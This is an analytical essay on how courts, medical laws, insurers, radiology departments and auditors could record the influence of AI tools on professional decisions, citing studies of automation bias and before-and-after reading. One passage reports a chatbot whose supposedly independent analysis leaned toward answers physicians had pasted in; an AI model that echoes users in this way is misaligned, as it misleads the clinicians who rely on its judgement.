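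A language model can also write a competent justification for either side within seconds, so a well-argued judgment is no longer much evidence that the judge worked through the argument. The comparison with clerks only partly supports the English position. A judge can ask a clerk why a memo leaves something out, and each clerk works for one judge, whereas a single model's tendencies could influence hundreds of judges in the same direction without any one decision looking odd.

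The defence of privacy is strongest for questions of law, which an appeal court can decide afresh. It is much weaker for findings of fact and matters of discretion, such as whether a witness was truthful or how long a sentence should be. An unexamined AI suggestion could do the most damage on these questions, yet appeal courts generally defer to the trial judge on them and so give the published reasons the least scrutiny.

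### What the losing party could detect

Suppose the cheesemaker's claim against the warehouse goes to trial. The night manager testifies that she went downstairs within minutes of the alarm, then concedes under questioning that it may have been an hour. The judge has an AI tool summarise the testimony. The summary omits the concession and describes the manager's account as consistent. The judge relies on the summary, finds that the manager acted promptly, and rules for the warehouse.

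| Approach | What the judgment would reveal | What the cheesemaker could detect |
|---|---|---|
| English guidance | The finding that the manager was consistent | That the finding conflicts with the transcript, but not why |
| T-323 | Also that the judge used an AI summary of the testimony, and which finding relied on it | A likely source of the error, but not what the summary left out |
| Newsom's appendix | Also the request and the full summary | The missing concession |

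Under the English guidance, the judge has broken the rule about reading the underlying documents, but the cheesemaker cannot know that. The appeal court would probably assume that the judge had weighed the concession and believed the manager anyway. Under T-323, the cheesemaker could argue that the judge had relied on a summary instead of her own assessment. The appendix would make that argument much stronger, because the court could compare the summary with the transcript line by line. Even then, the cheesemaker could not tell whether the judge had doubted the manager before she read the summary, or had run other queries and left them out.

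T-323 and the appendix also fail if the judge no longer recognises what the AI contributed, just as an author might remember a chatbot's suggestion as her own idea.

Padilla and Newsom disclosed their use of AI with the judgment, too late for the parties to respond before the court decided. English judges often send the lawyers a draft judgment so that they can point out slips before it becomes final. A judge could do the same with an AI summary of the evidence before making up her mind. The cheesemaker's lawyer could then correct the summary just by pointing to the page of the transcript that contains the concession, and nobody would have to prove afterwards what had influenced the judge.

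## Medicine: notices to patients and entries in the record

A doctor answers to her hospital and licensing board for a diagnosis. The patient also depends on it, as do the colleagues who read it in his chart when they take over his care. A colleague may need to spot a wrong diagnosis the same night, whereas an appeal court can correct a judgment months later.

Suppose a man arrives at a Texas hospital, short of breath and with a sharp pain when he inhales. In one version, he tells the doctor that he has just spent fourteen hours on a coach, and she suspects a blood clot in the lung. She asks an AI tool for likely diagnoses. The tool uses only his chart, which doesn't mention the journey, and ranks pneumonia first. She changes her mind without checking why its answer differed from hers, and types "pneumonia, clot unlikely". In the other version, she diagnoses pneumonia herself from an X-ray,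 and an AI scribe writes the note from a recording of the consultation.

### What Texas requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's medical record. Practitioners must stay within the scope of their licence, obey any other law that restricts the use, and review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also disclose their use of AI to their patients.

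The duty to disclose depends on what the AI is used for, so it is better targeted than a rule that covers any use of AI. The doctor has to tell the man about the tool that suggested pneumonia, but not about the scribe. Oddly, the duty to review AI-made records is a condition of using AI for diagnosis, so, read literally, it may not apply to a doctor who uses AI only as a scribe.

The Act sets no wording for the disclosure and, as the National Law Review points out, does not specify whether it should be spoken or written. It also does not tie the disclosure to a particular visit. A clinic could argue that one line on its registration form, "Our doctors may use AI to help with diagnosis," is enough.

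Texas's second law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026 and has a much broader trigger. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a provider must give a notice whenever AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment". But the provider only has to tell the patient that he "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which doesn't describe the man in the example, because he interacted with a doctor who used the AI.

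Summaries of the law differ on when AI use must be disclosed. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes a duty to disclose whenever a health care service uses AI. Pierce's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (2025), written for the Texas Medical Association, describes a duty to disclose when the patient interacts with the AI. The man gets a notice in both versions under the first reading, but may get none in either under the second.

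Except in emergencies, the notice is due by the day the service begins. The doctor may not have opened the tool by then, so the notice cannot include what the tool suggested or whether she changed her mind. The provider may also deliver the notice as a link to a web page. A clinic that wants to comply with both laws will probably give every patient the same form at check-in, which loses the useful distinction SB 1188 draws between diagnosis and other tasks.

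Neither law requires the doctor to identify the output she used, state whether it changed her diagnosis, or mention AI in the chart. SB 1188 does require every electronic record to have a space for biological sex and an option for recording what providers tell each other about the patient's metabolic health and diet. The Medical Board and other state agencies can adopt rules to implement the Act, so they may be able to add an entry for AI.

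Enforcement concerns missing notices more than bad decisions. Under SB 1188, the state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a licensing agency can discipline a provider after three violations. Under HB 149, the attorney general must first allow 60 days to fix the problem, and patients cannot sue. A clinic can fix a missing notice by changing its forms, but that doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who gave the notice has met her duty to disclose, even if she followed the tool uncritically.

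### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, regulates AI-generated messages to patients, not the use of AI in diagnosis. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to or speak with patients about clinical matters, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills.

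Under AB 3030, the doctor who abandoned her suspicion of a clot would not have to disclose anything, because she wrote every word herself. If she diagnosed pneumonia unaided and had AI draft the man's discharge instructions, she would have to label them only if no clinician had reviewed them. The law therefore cannot reveal AI's influence on a diagnosis. It was designed to warn patients when no clinician has checked what they are reading.

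The exemption makes sense for that purpose, and it follows the Civil Justice Council's reasoning on skeleton arguments. It also gives hospitals a reason to have someone read the drafts, particularly if they fear that a label would reduce patients' trust. But the patient sees no certification, only a message without a disclaimer, and the law sets no minimum for a review. A doctor with forty messages to answer at the end of a shift could approve each draft after a few seconds, and her patients would reasonably assume that she had written them.

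Other states require disclosure in different circumstances. Utah requires doctors to disclose generative AI prominently when a patient interacts with it in a "high-risk" exchange, such as one that collects health information and gives personal medical advice. An Illinois psychotherapy law, which does not apply to physicians, requires written notice and the client's consent before a therapist uses AI to support a recorded or transcribed session. The client can therefore refuse, a right the Texas provisions don't give patients.

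### What the patient, the colleague and the auditor can learn

In the first version of the case, the hospital admits the man, and another doctor takes over at night. Each person who might catch the mistake would learn one thing from a notice, another from a note in the chart, and another from the system's logs.

| | The patient | The night doctor | The hospital or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | AI may have played a part, so he can ask about it | Nothing, since the notice goes to the patient | Whether the clinic gave the notice |
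| Note in the chart on what the tool suggested | The suggestion, if he asks for his chart and understands it | The first doctor suspected a clot until the tool ranked pneumonia first | The doctor's own account of the influence |
| System logs | Very little without expert help | Nothing in time to act on | What the tool displayed and when the diagnosis changed, if the system stored both |

The notice might still help the man if it prompted him to ask what information the AI had used, because the doctor might then realise that the coach journey wasn't included. But he is ill, has just signed several forms, and has no particular reason to ask.

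The night doctor could do far more with a short note such as "I first suspected a clot. The AI tool ranked pneumonia higher, using the chart alone." He would probably ask the patient what the chart had left out, then order a scan. Without the note, he is likely to assume that "clot unlikely" means a colleague examined the patient and ruled out a clot.

Marking AI-written passages would help only with the scribe's note. A chart partly records what the patient reported, and an AI scribe that shortens "no pain in my leg until yesterday" to "no pain in leg" removes a possible sign of a clot. A colleague who knew that software had written the sentence could ask the patient again. The original recording would help even more, as it would with a witness statement.

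A rule requiring a note for every AI suggestion would make the important notes hard to find. Doctors already complain about the length of charts, and a note that the tool agreed with the doctor adds little that a colleague needs to know. A narrower rule would require a note only when the doctor changes a diagnosis or drops a test after seeing an AI output. But this relies on the doctor to notice the change, and a doctor who consulted the tool before forming a view has no earlier view to report.

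Logs don't depend on her memory. US privacy rules already require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but those records don't have to include what an AI tool displayed. They might show that she opened the tool at 9.10 p.m. and entered pneumonia at 9.14. That would suggest the tool influenced her but wouldn't establish it, since she may have examined the man again in those four minutes.

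A Texas regulator may not learn what an AI system contributed to a particular patient's diagnosis. After a complaint under HB 149, the attorney general can demand high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, data and outputs, along with its performance measures and known limitations, but these describe the system in general. The attorney general can also demand other documents "reasonably necessary" to an investigation, which could include logs. Someone must suspect a violation and complain before any of these demands can be made.

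### The federal label for decision-support tools

Federal rules instead require a thorough description of the tool and do not address its individual uses. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software in which US hospitals keep patient records. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required certified software to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied, such as a warning score for sepsis. People often call this set of attributes a model card.

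According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes include the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to access a plain-language version from within the software.

ONC has now abolished the model card requirement. Its HTI-5 rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's procedural review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The final rule removes only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the proposed version, but ONC kept its proposal to end the model card requirement.

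According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC proposed removing the cards on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety.

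The commenters have the better argument on readership. A doctor with a breathless patient won't stop to read about training data, but a committee deciding whether to install the tool might. If the card showed that the tool used only chart entries, the committee could add an on-screen reminder that the tool doesn't take into account what patients say. That reminder might have prevented the mistake about the clot. Low readership at the bedside is weak evidence that the cards were useless, although it does not prove that committees used them well.

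The cards had limits even while ONC required them. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, so it did not apply to a chatbot on a doctor's phone. A card is also the same for every patient, so a hospital can learn from it that a tool is unsuitable for some group of patients, but not that a doctor deferred to the tool in a particular case.

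From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will generally have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, monitor the tools themselves, and record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.

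### When an insurer refuses to pay

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before the patient receives it. State laws on AI in these decisions generally limit how much the software may contribute to a refusal, rather than relying on disclosure alone.

In Nebraska, an algorithm cannot be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must disclose that they use AI in such reviews. Texas's SB 815 is worded more strictly, and an automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Arizona's law doesn't single out AI, but requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. California's SB 1120 reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals,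 who must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

The difference between "sole basis" and "wholly or partly" could decide many cases. Suppose an insurer's software marks a request for back surgery "criteria not met". A doctor employed by the insurer sees the mark, glances at the file and signs the refusal. In Nebraska the insurer can argue that the software was not the sole basis, because the doctor also looked at the file. In Texas the result depends on what "make" means. If it means contributing to the refusal, the insurer has broken the law, but if it means issuing the refusal, only the doctor made it.

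Texas leaves another gap by still permitting AI for administrative support. If the software only summarised the file but left out six months of failed physiotherapy, the doctor might refuse the surgery because simpler treatment didn't seem to have been tried. The insurer could call the summary administrative even though it was the reason for the refusal.

An insurance regulator could ask, as in the SCHUFA case, how often reviewers follow the software. Maryland collects some of the data needed to answer this, since it requires insurers to report quarterly whether they used AI in adverse decisions. But a count of refusals involving AI would leave out the cases in which a reviewer overruled the software and approved the care.

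Records from WISeR, a federal pilot in which Medicare uses AI to review requests for treatment in six states, include the missing half. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate after human clinical review was 84 percent. Out of every 100 requests, then, reviewers approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not:

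(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) ≈ 58 percent

Reviewers who overrule the software that often are not simply copying it. But the figure isn't an error rate, because the AI may have passed on some requests as uncertain without recommending refusal. It also doesn't show whether anyone properly examined the remaining 16, which matters because the pilot's vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied care. Even so, the two percentages show more about the AI's influence than a statement on every letter that a clinician had reviewed the case.

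### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a system that depends even less on disclosure. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health, a telehealth company, use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients know they are dealing with AI, so a notice would add little. The overseers learn about the AI by checking its decisions.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians check fewer of the AI's prescriptions as it proceeds. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake that the physician finds a few days late.

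How much the first two stages can reveal depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose the AI chooses wrongly for 1 patient in 100, and the physician recognises every wrong choice. The chance of seeing no mistakes at all is:

- among the first 100 patients, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent
- among the first 500 patients, 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

Finding no mistakes in the first stage would therefore be weak evidence that mistakes are rare. Finding none in 500 cases would be good evidence that they are rarer than 1 in 100, but little evidence about a mistake that affects 1 patient in 5,000. The physician may also miss some errors, especially in the first stage if she sees the AI's choice before making her own.

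Utah holds the company answerable for prescriptions that no physician approves in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and prohibits its terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The company must also supply data to the state or to auditors the state has vetted. Individual patients' data must be de-identified before it goes to outside reviewers. If the AI works from photographs of faces, de-identification could remove some of what a reviewer needs to recheck a decision.

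A falling schedule assumes that later patients resemble the first 500 and that the software stays the same. Changes to the agreed methods and safety protocol need written approval from all parties. The state could use its power of approval to restart the count whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

The approach suits acne prescriptions because the AI makes a complete decision that a physician can compare with her own. The Texas hospital could sample charts in the same way, but a reviewer who read "pneumonia, clot unlikely" would be assessing the doctor and the tool together. To assess them separately, the hospital would need the tool's ranking and a record of the doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing it.

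## Radiology: comparing the reading before and after AI

Radiology suits the kind of record the Texas hospital would need. A radiologist examines a fixed set of images and gives a short answer, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", and an AI tool gives the same kind of answer. Comparing her answers before and after she sees the AI output is much simpler than tracing an idea through a conversation with a chatbot.

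### Sequential and concurrent reading

In *sequential reading*, the radiologist interprets the images and records a conclusion before seeing the AI output. She can then keep or change her conclusion. In *concurrent reading*, the AI output is on the screen from the start, so there is no first judgement to compare with the final one. If she reports a tumour that the AI also marked, she may not know whether she would have found it without the mark.

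Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, helped by an AI tool that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight had to enter a provisional answer first. The first group reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, and the second group reported 65 percent.

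The concurrent readers followed the tool more closely whether or not it was right. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, they scored 96 percent when the tool was right and 62 percent when it was wrong, compared with 94 and 66 percent for the sequential readers. These gaps are small for a study with 19 participants, but they are in the expected direction.

The sequential readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of the cases where they and the tool had disagreed. That is surprisingly few, because the tool was more accurate than they were (94 percent against 90). People may be reluctant to give up an answer once they have committed to it. If so, asking for a first judgement changes the influence that the hospital is trying to measure, and radiologists who rarely change their minds in sequential reading may still often defer to the tool when they read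 concurrently.

The first judgement is also useless as a baseline if the radiologist has already seen the AI's conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a screening programme in which radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in the list of cases waiting to be read. Some chose which viewing software to use partly because of that tag. First readings stored as "unaided" in such a system would come from radiologists who already knew the AI's answer.

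### How far one estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure influence with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (AI − initial)

Suppose a radiologist puts a woman's risk of cancer at 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 80 percent, and then settles on 65 percent. The weight is (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.75, so the radiologist moved three-quarters of the way to the AI estimate. A weight of 0 means the radiologist kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means the radiologist adopted the AI estimate.

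Suppose she had started at 60 percent instead. The AI estimate and her final answer are the same, but the weight is only (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.25. A hospital that used concurrent reading would have only the 80 and the 65 on file in both cases, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula is unreliable in some cases. The weight is undefined when the radiologist and the AI agree from the start, because the divisor is zero. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If she starts at 78, the AI estimate is 80 and she ends at 82, the weight is 2, although her estimate changed little.

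A normalised version avoids this by dividing the size of her change by the sum of that change and her remaining distance from the AI estimate, but it ignores direction. If a radiologist drops from 20 to 10 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 80 percent, she has moved away from the advice, and the original formula gives −0.17. The normalised version gives 10 ÷ (10 + 70) = 0.125, which looks like mild deference.

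Rosbach and colleagues used the normalised version in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. On average they moved about halfway to the prediction (a weight of 0.51). The weight was 0.48 with no time limit and 0.54 with ten seconds per image.

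A sensible person moves roughly halfway toward honest, independent advice, so the average alone is not alarming. Judging a particular move requires knowing the correct answer, which Rosbach and colleagues did because other experts had already labelled the cells. They checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted readings, the expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side. Of these moves, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

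The experts' estimates nevertheless got closer to the truth on average, so a laboratory that tracked only average error would have seen an improvement. Some of the 67 reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers. The experiment had no group that read the images twice without AI.

### Which disagreements the radiologist gives up

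Many radiological answers are yes or no. For these, the useful measure is the *switch rate*, the share of disagreements in which the radiologist changes her answer to the AI's. Suppose a hospital stores 1,000 sequential readings by one radiologist. She and the AI disagree on 100 of them, and the hospital later establishes which answer was right in each case.

| | AI right, her first answer wrong | AI wrong, her first answer right |
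|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 70 | 30 |
| She switched to the AI's answer | 63 | 18 |
| Switch rate | 90% | 60% |

The radiologist accepted 90 percent of the AI's corrections when her first reading was wrong, which is good. But when she was right and the AI was wrong, she gave up her correct answer 60 percent of the time, which is over-reliance.

Her overall accuracy would not show this. She changed 63 answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so she ended with 45 more correct answers than she would have had alone. If she had copied the AI whenever they disagreed, she would have gained 70 and lost 30, for a net gain of 40. Her training and judgement therefore added five correct answers, out of a possible 30, beyond what copying would have given her.

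No single disclosure could reveal the problem. In each of the 81 cases where she switched, she could truthfully write, "I changed my reading after considering the AI output," whether the switch was one of the 63 good ones or the 18 bad ones. A notice telling the patient that the hospital uses AI would reveal even less.

The total of 81 switches is ambiguous too. A radiologist who switched just as readily whether the AI was right or wrong would have made about 57 good switches and 24 bad ones. An unusually discerning radiologist might have made 70 good switches and 11 bad ones. The hospital needs the correct answers to tell the two apart.

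Correct diagnoses can be hard to get. A biopsy settles many questions about cancer, but doctors mostly order one when the final reading is suspicious. If the radiologist rightly suspects a tumour but drops the suspicion because the AI rated the scan normal, nobody takes a biopsy, and the mistake may not be discovered until the tumour has grown. A hospital that relied on biopsies would therefore undercount the worst switches. It could instead ask a panel of experts to reread all the disagreements without seeing either answer. The stored first readings make this practical, because the panel has to reread only 100 scans rather than 1,000.

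Hospitals should watch the first rate as well as the second. A low first rate means the radiologist is disregarding good advice, and there is evidence that this happens. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people update their beliefs, discusses earlier data in which radiologists kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. The veterinary radiologists at Mars seem to have done the same.

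### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the best-known demonstration in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

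| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm compared with having no AI. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so correct suggestions may account for part of the 80 percent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

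Experience protected readers better in a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers rated 20 scans both with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The last result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each group had so few readers.

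AI errors seem to mislead physicians even when they are trained to use AI and free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had been trained to use AI and could decide whether to consult it. One group had access to AI advice containing errors, and the other to error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the other group about 14 points less. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the effect of its errors rather than of "AI exposure", to which the newsletter attributes the difference.

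Studies that do not record the reader's judgement before showing the AI's output can also mistake ordinary error for deference to the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

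*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the record a hospital might keep. Ten trainees each read mammograms of 223 breasts, producing 2,230 readings. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the AI output and their own first answers, and could revise those answers. They changed the category in 216 readings (9.7 percent). Of these changes, 131 brought the category closer to the verdict of two expert radiologists and 80 took it further away.

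The researchers also required the trainees to pick a reason for every change. The trainees attributed 79 of the 216 changes to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, and 70 to "trust in AI over initial judgment". The second reason is close to an admission of undue influence as defined earlier, since the trainee reports deferring to the output rather than finding something new in the image. None of the disclosure rules for doctors described so far would have elicited that admission.

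In another 325 readings, the trainees kept the category but changed their confidence, usually upwards. They attributed 271 of these changes to trust in the AI. A hospital that stored only categories would have no record of changes in confidence, even though a more confident radiologist is presumably less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. As in the pathology experiment, nobody did a second reading without AI, so the trainees might have become more confident just from seeing the images again.

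### What mock jurors made of a disagreement

A stored record that a radiologist disagreed with the AI can become evidence in a malpractice suit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI.

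A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a similar case. This time, in every version, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist overruled it. Half the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, with the AI output. The rest read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, first without the AI output and then with it.

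| Study | What participants read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found it | nearly 75% |
| Follow-up | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| Follow-up | The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI output | 52.9% |

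The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same throughout the follow-up study. When the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI output, roughly the whole penalty for overruling a correct AI disappeared. Carey suggests in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that participants were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist had rejected its finding in both versions. More likely, participants saw the first reading as extra care.

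A radiologist who stands by her own view is therefore probably better off with a before-and-after record than with a record of the AI output alone. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals already keep the AI's marks permanently on stored images, so a patient's lawyer there can prove that the AI found the bleed. A stored first reading would add the evidence that seems to help the radiologist.

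The experiments did not test the case in which the radiologist sees the bleed, the AI rates the scan normal, and she changes her mind. The stored readings would then show that she had the right answer and abandoned it, as the radiologist in the example did 18 times. Such a record would probably not make mock jurors more lenient. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that it is unknown whether reading twice reduces liability at all when the AI misses the abnormality.

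Fear of a lawsuit could also distort the readings. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives to go along with AI, because a patient's lawyer can use it against them if they disagree with the AI and are wrong. A radiologist may therefore switch to the AI's answer against her better judgement. Another, more worried about how a changed reading would look on the record, may refuse to switch even when the AI is right. Both behaviours would make the switch rates unreliable and could harm patients.

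All this evidence concerns lay jurors in the United States. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some other countries. They set out to test whether these experts, like US jurors, hold doctors liable more often for rejecting AI advice.

### Recording every reading or a sample

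The objections to keeping before-and-after records are that they may lead to lawsuits, that they take time, and that radiologists may do better when they see the AI output straight away.

The evidence on time is mixed. At Mars, the two groups' average times per image differed by no more than about two seconds. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who had to answer before consulting it took 57 seconds longer per case than those who consulted it first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was no longer easily explained by chance.

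The same trial supports the objection about accuracy. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 percent overall and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that again could be chance. But the AI-first group did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. Concurrent reading doesn't always help, though. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, readers rated scans about as consistently with AI as without it.

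Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem when physicians answered first and then pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its analysis seemed to lean towards what they had written. A hospital should store the physician's first answer where the AI cannot read it, or apparent agreement between physician and AI will mean little.

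Virtual Radiologic, which reads scans remotely for hospitals, avoids much of the extra work by running the AI last. Carey reports that the radiologist signs the report before it is compared with the AI output. If the two differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. The signed report and any amendment serve as a before-and-after record, and only the disagreements take extra time. However, a treating doctor might act on the first report before the correction arrives.

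A hospital that prefers concurrent reading could make only a sample of its readings sequential. The software would choose the cases at random, since the radiologist might pick easy ones, and would withhold the AI output until she had answered. At 57 extra seconds each, 1,000 sequential readings would add almost 16 hours. Making only 10 percent of them sequential would add about an hour and a half.

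The difficulty is that the informative cases are rare. In the example, only 30 of 1,000 readings were ones where the AI was wrong and the radiologist had been right. With so few, the margin of error on the 60 percent switch rate is about 18 percentage points either way. To cut it to 10 points, the hospital would need this many such cases:

0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 92

At 30 per 1,000, that takes about 3,100 recorded readings, or 31,000 scans if one in ten is sampled. A large department could reach that number by pooling its radiologists' readings, but would rarely learn much about any one radiologist. More readings are needed as the AI improves. If it were wrong in only 5 of every 100 disagreements, the hospital would need about 18,000 recorded readings, though over-reliance would then do less damage. Testing radiologists on archived scans with known outcomes and deliberately wrong AI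 output would give an answer much sooner, if they behave in the test as they do at work.

A sample also measures only how radiologists behave when they have to answer first. If the Mars results apply here, radiologists defer somewhat more to the AI in the other 90 percent of readings, which are concurrent. The hospital can check this by comparing how often the final answer matches the AI's in the two groups. Because the software assigned the cases at random, a clear difference would show that the order of reading matters at the hospital too.

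A sample cannot explain an individual diagnosis, because the patient who complains will probably not be in it. Hospitals have a good case for storing the first reading every time for findings where a mistake is catastrophic and the answer is short, such as bleeding in the brain. The Mars experiment suggests that this would lose little of the AI's benefit. For urgent findings, the radiologists accepted 67 percent of the AI's flags when they saw them from the start and 65 percent when they had to answer first. For the other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Random sampling is enough for the rest, as long as the hospital uses it to judge the department and the tool rather than to defend or blame one radiologist.

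## Audit files: what the auditor must document

An auditor decides whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement and signs a public report on them. The evidence behind the report stays in a private file that the firm's reviewers and the regulator's inspectors can open but investors never see. Audit rules can therefore require much more detail about AI than a journal or court could sensibly publish.

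### The experienced-auditor test

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the audit file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work done, the evidence obtained, and the significant judgements and conclusions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, has nearly the same test in *AS 1215*. The version of AS 1215 that takes effect on 15 December 2026 also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, the proposal for the original US rule drew on a standard for government audits.

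Neither test mentions AI. To see how they apply, suppose an auditor is checking the accounts of the warehouse company that the cheesemaker is suing. She has to decide whether the company should set money aside in case it loses. She leans towards yes because the books show it paid earlier customers' claims in full despite the liability cap in its contracts. She asks her firm's AI assistant, which points to the cap and concludes that any loss would be small. She changes her mind and writes a memo that cites the cap.

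An outsider can follow that memo easily, but he cannot tell that the argument came from a model or that she had first leaned the other way. He can look for the evidence, though, which a reader of a court judgment usually cannot do. If she never asked a lawyer whether the earlier payments had waived the cap, the file will contain no answer. She cannot fill the gap from memory, because under AS 1215 an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but not replace it. The grants officer who prepares a defence a week after signing would fail this test.

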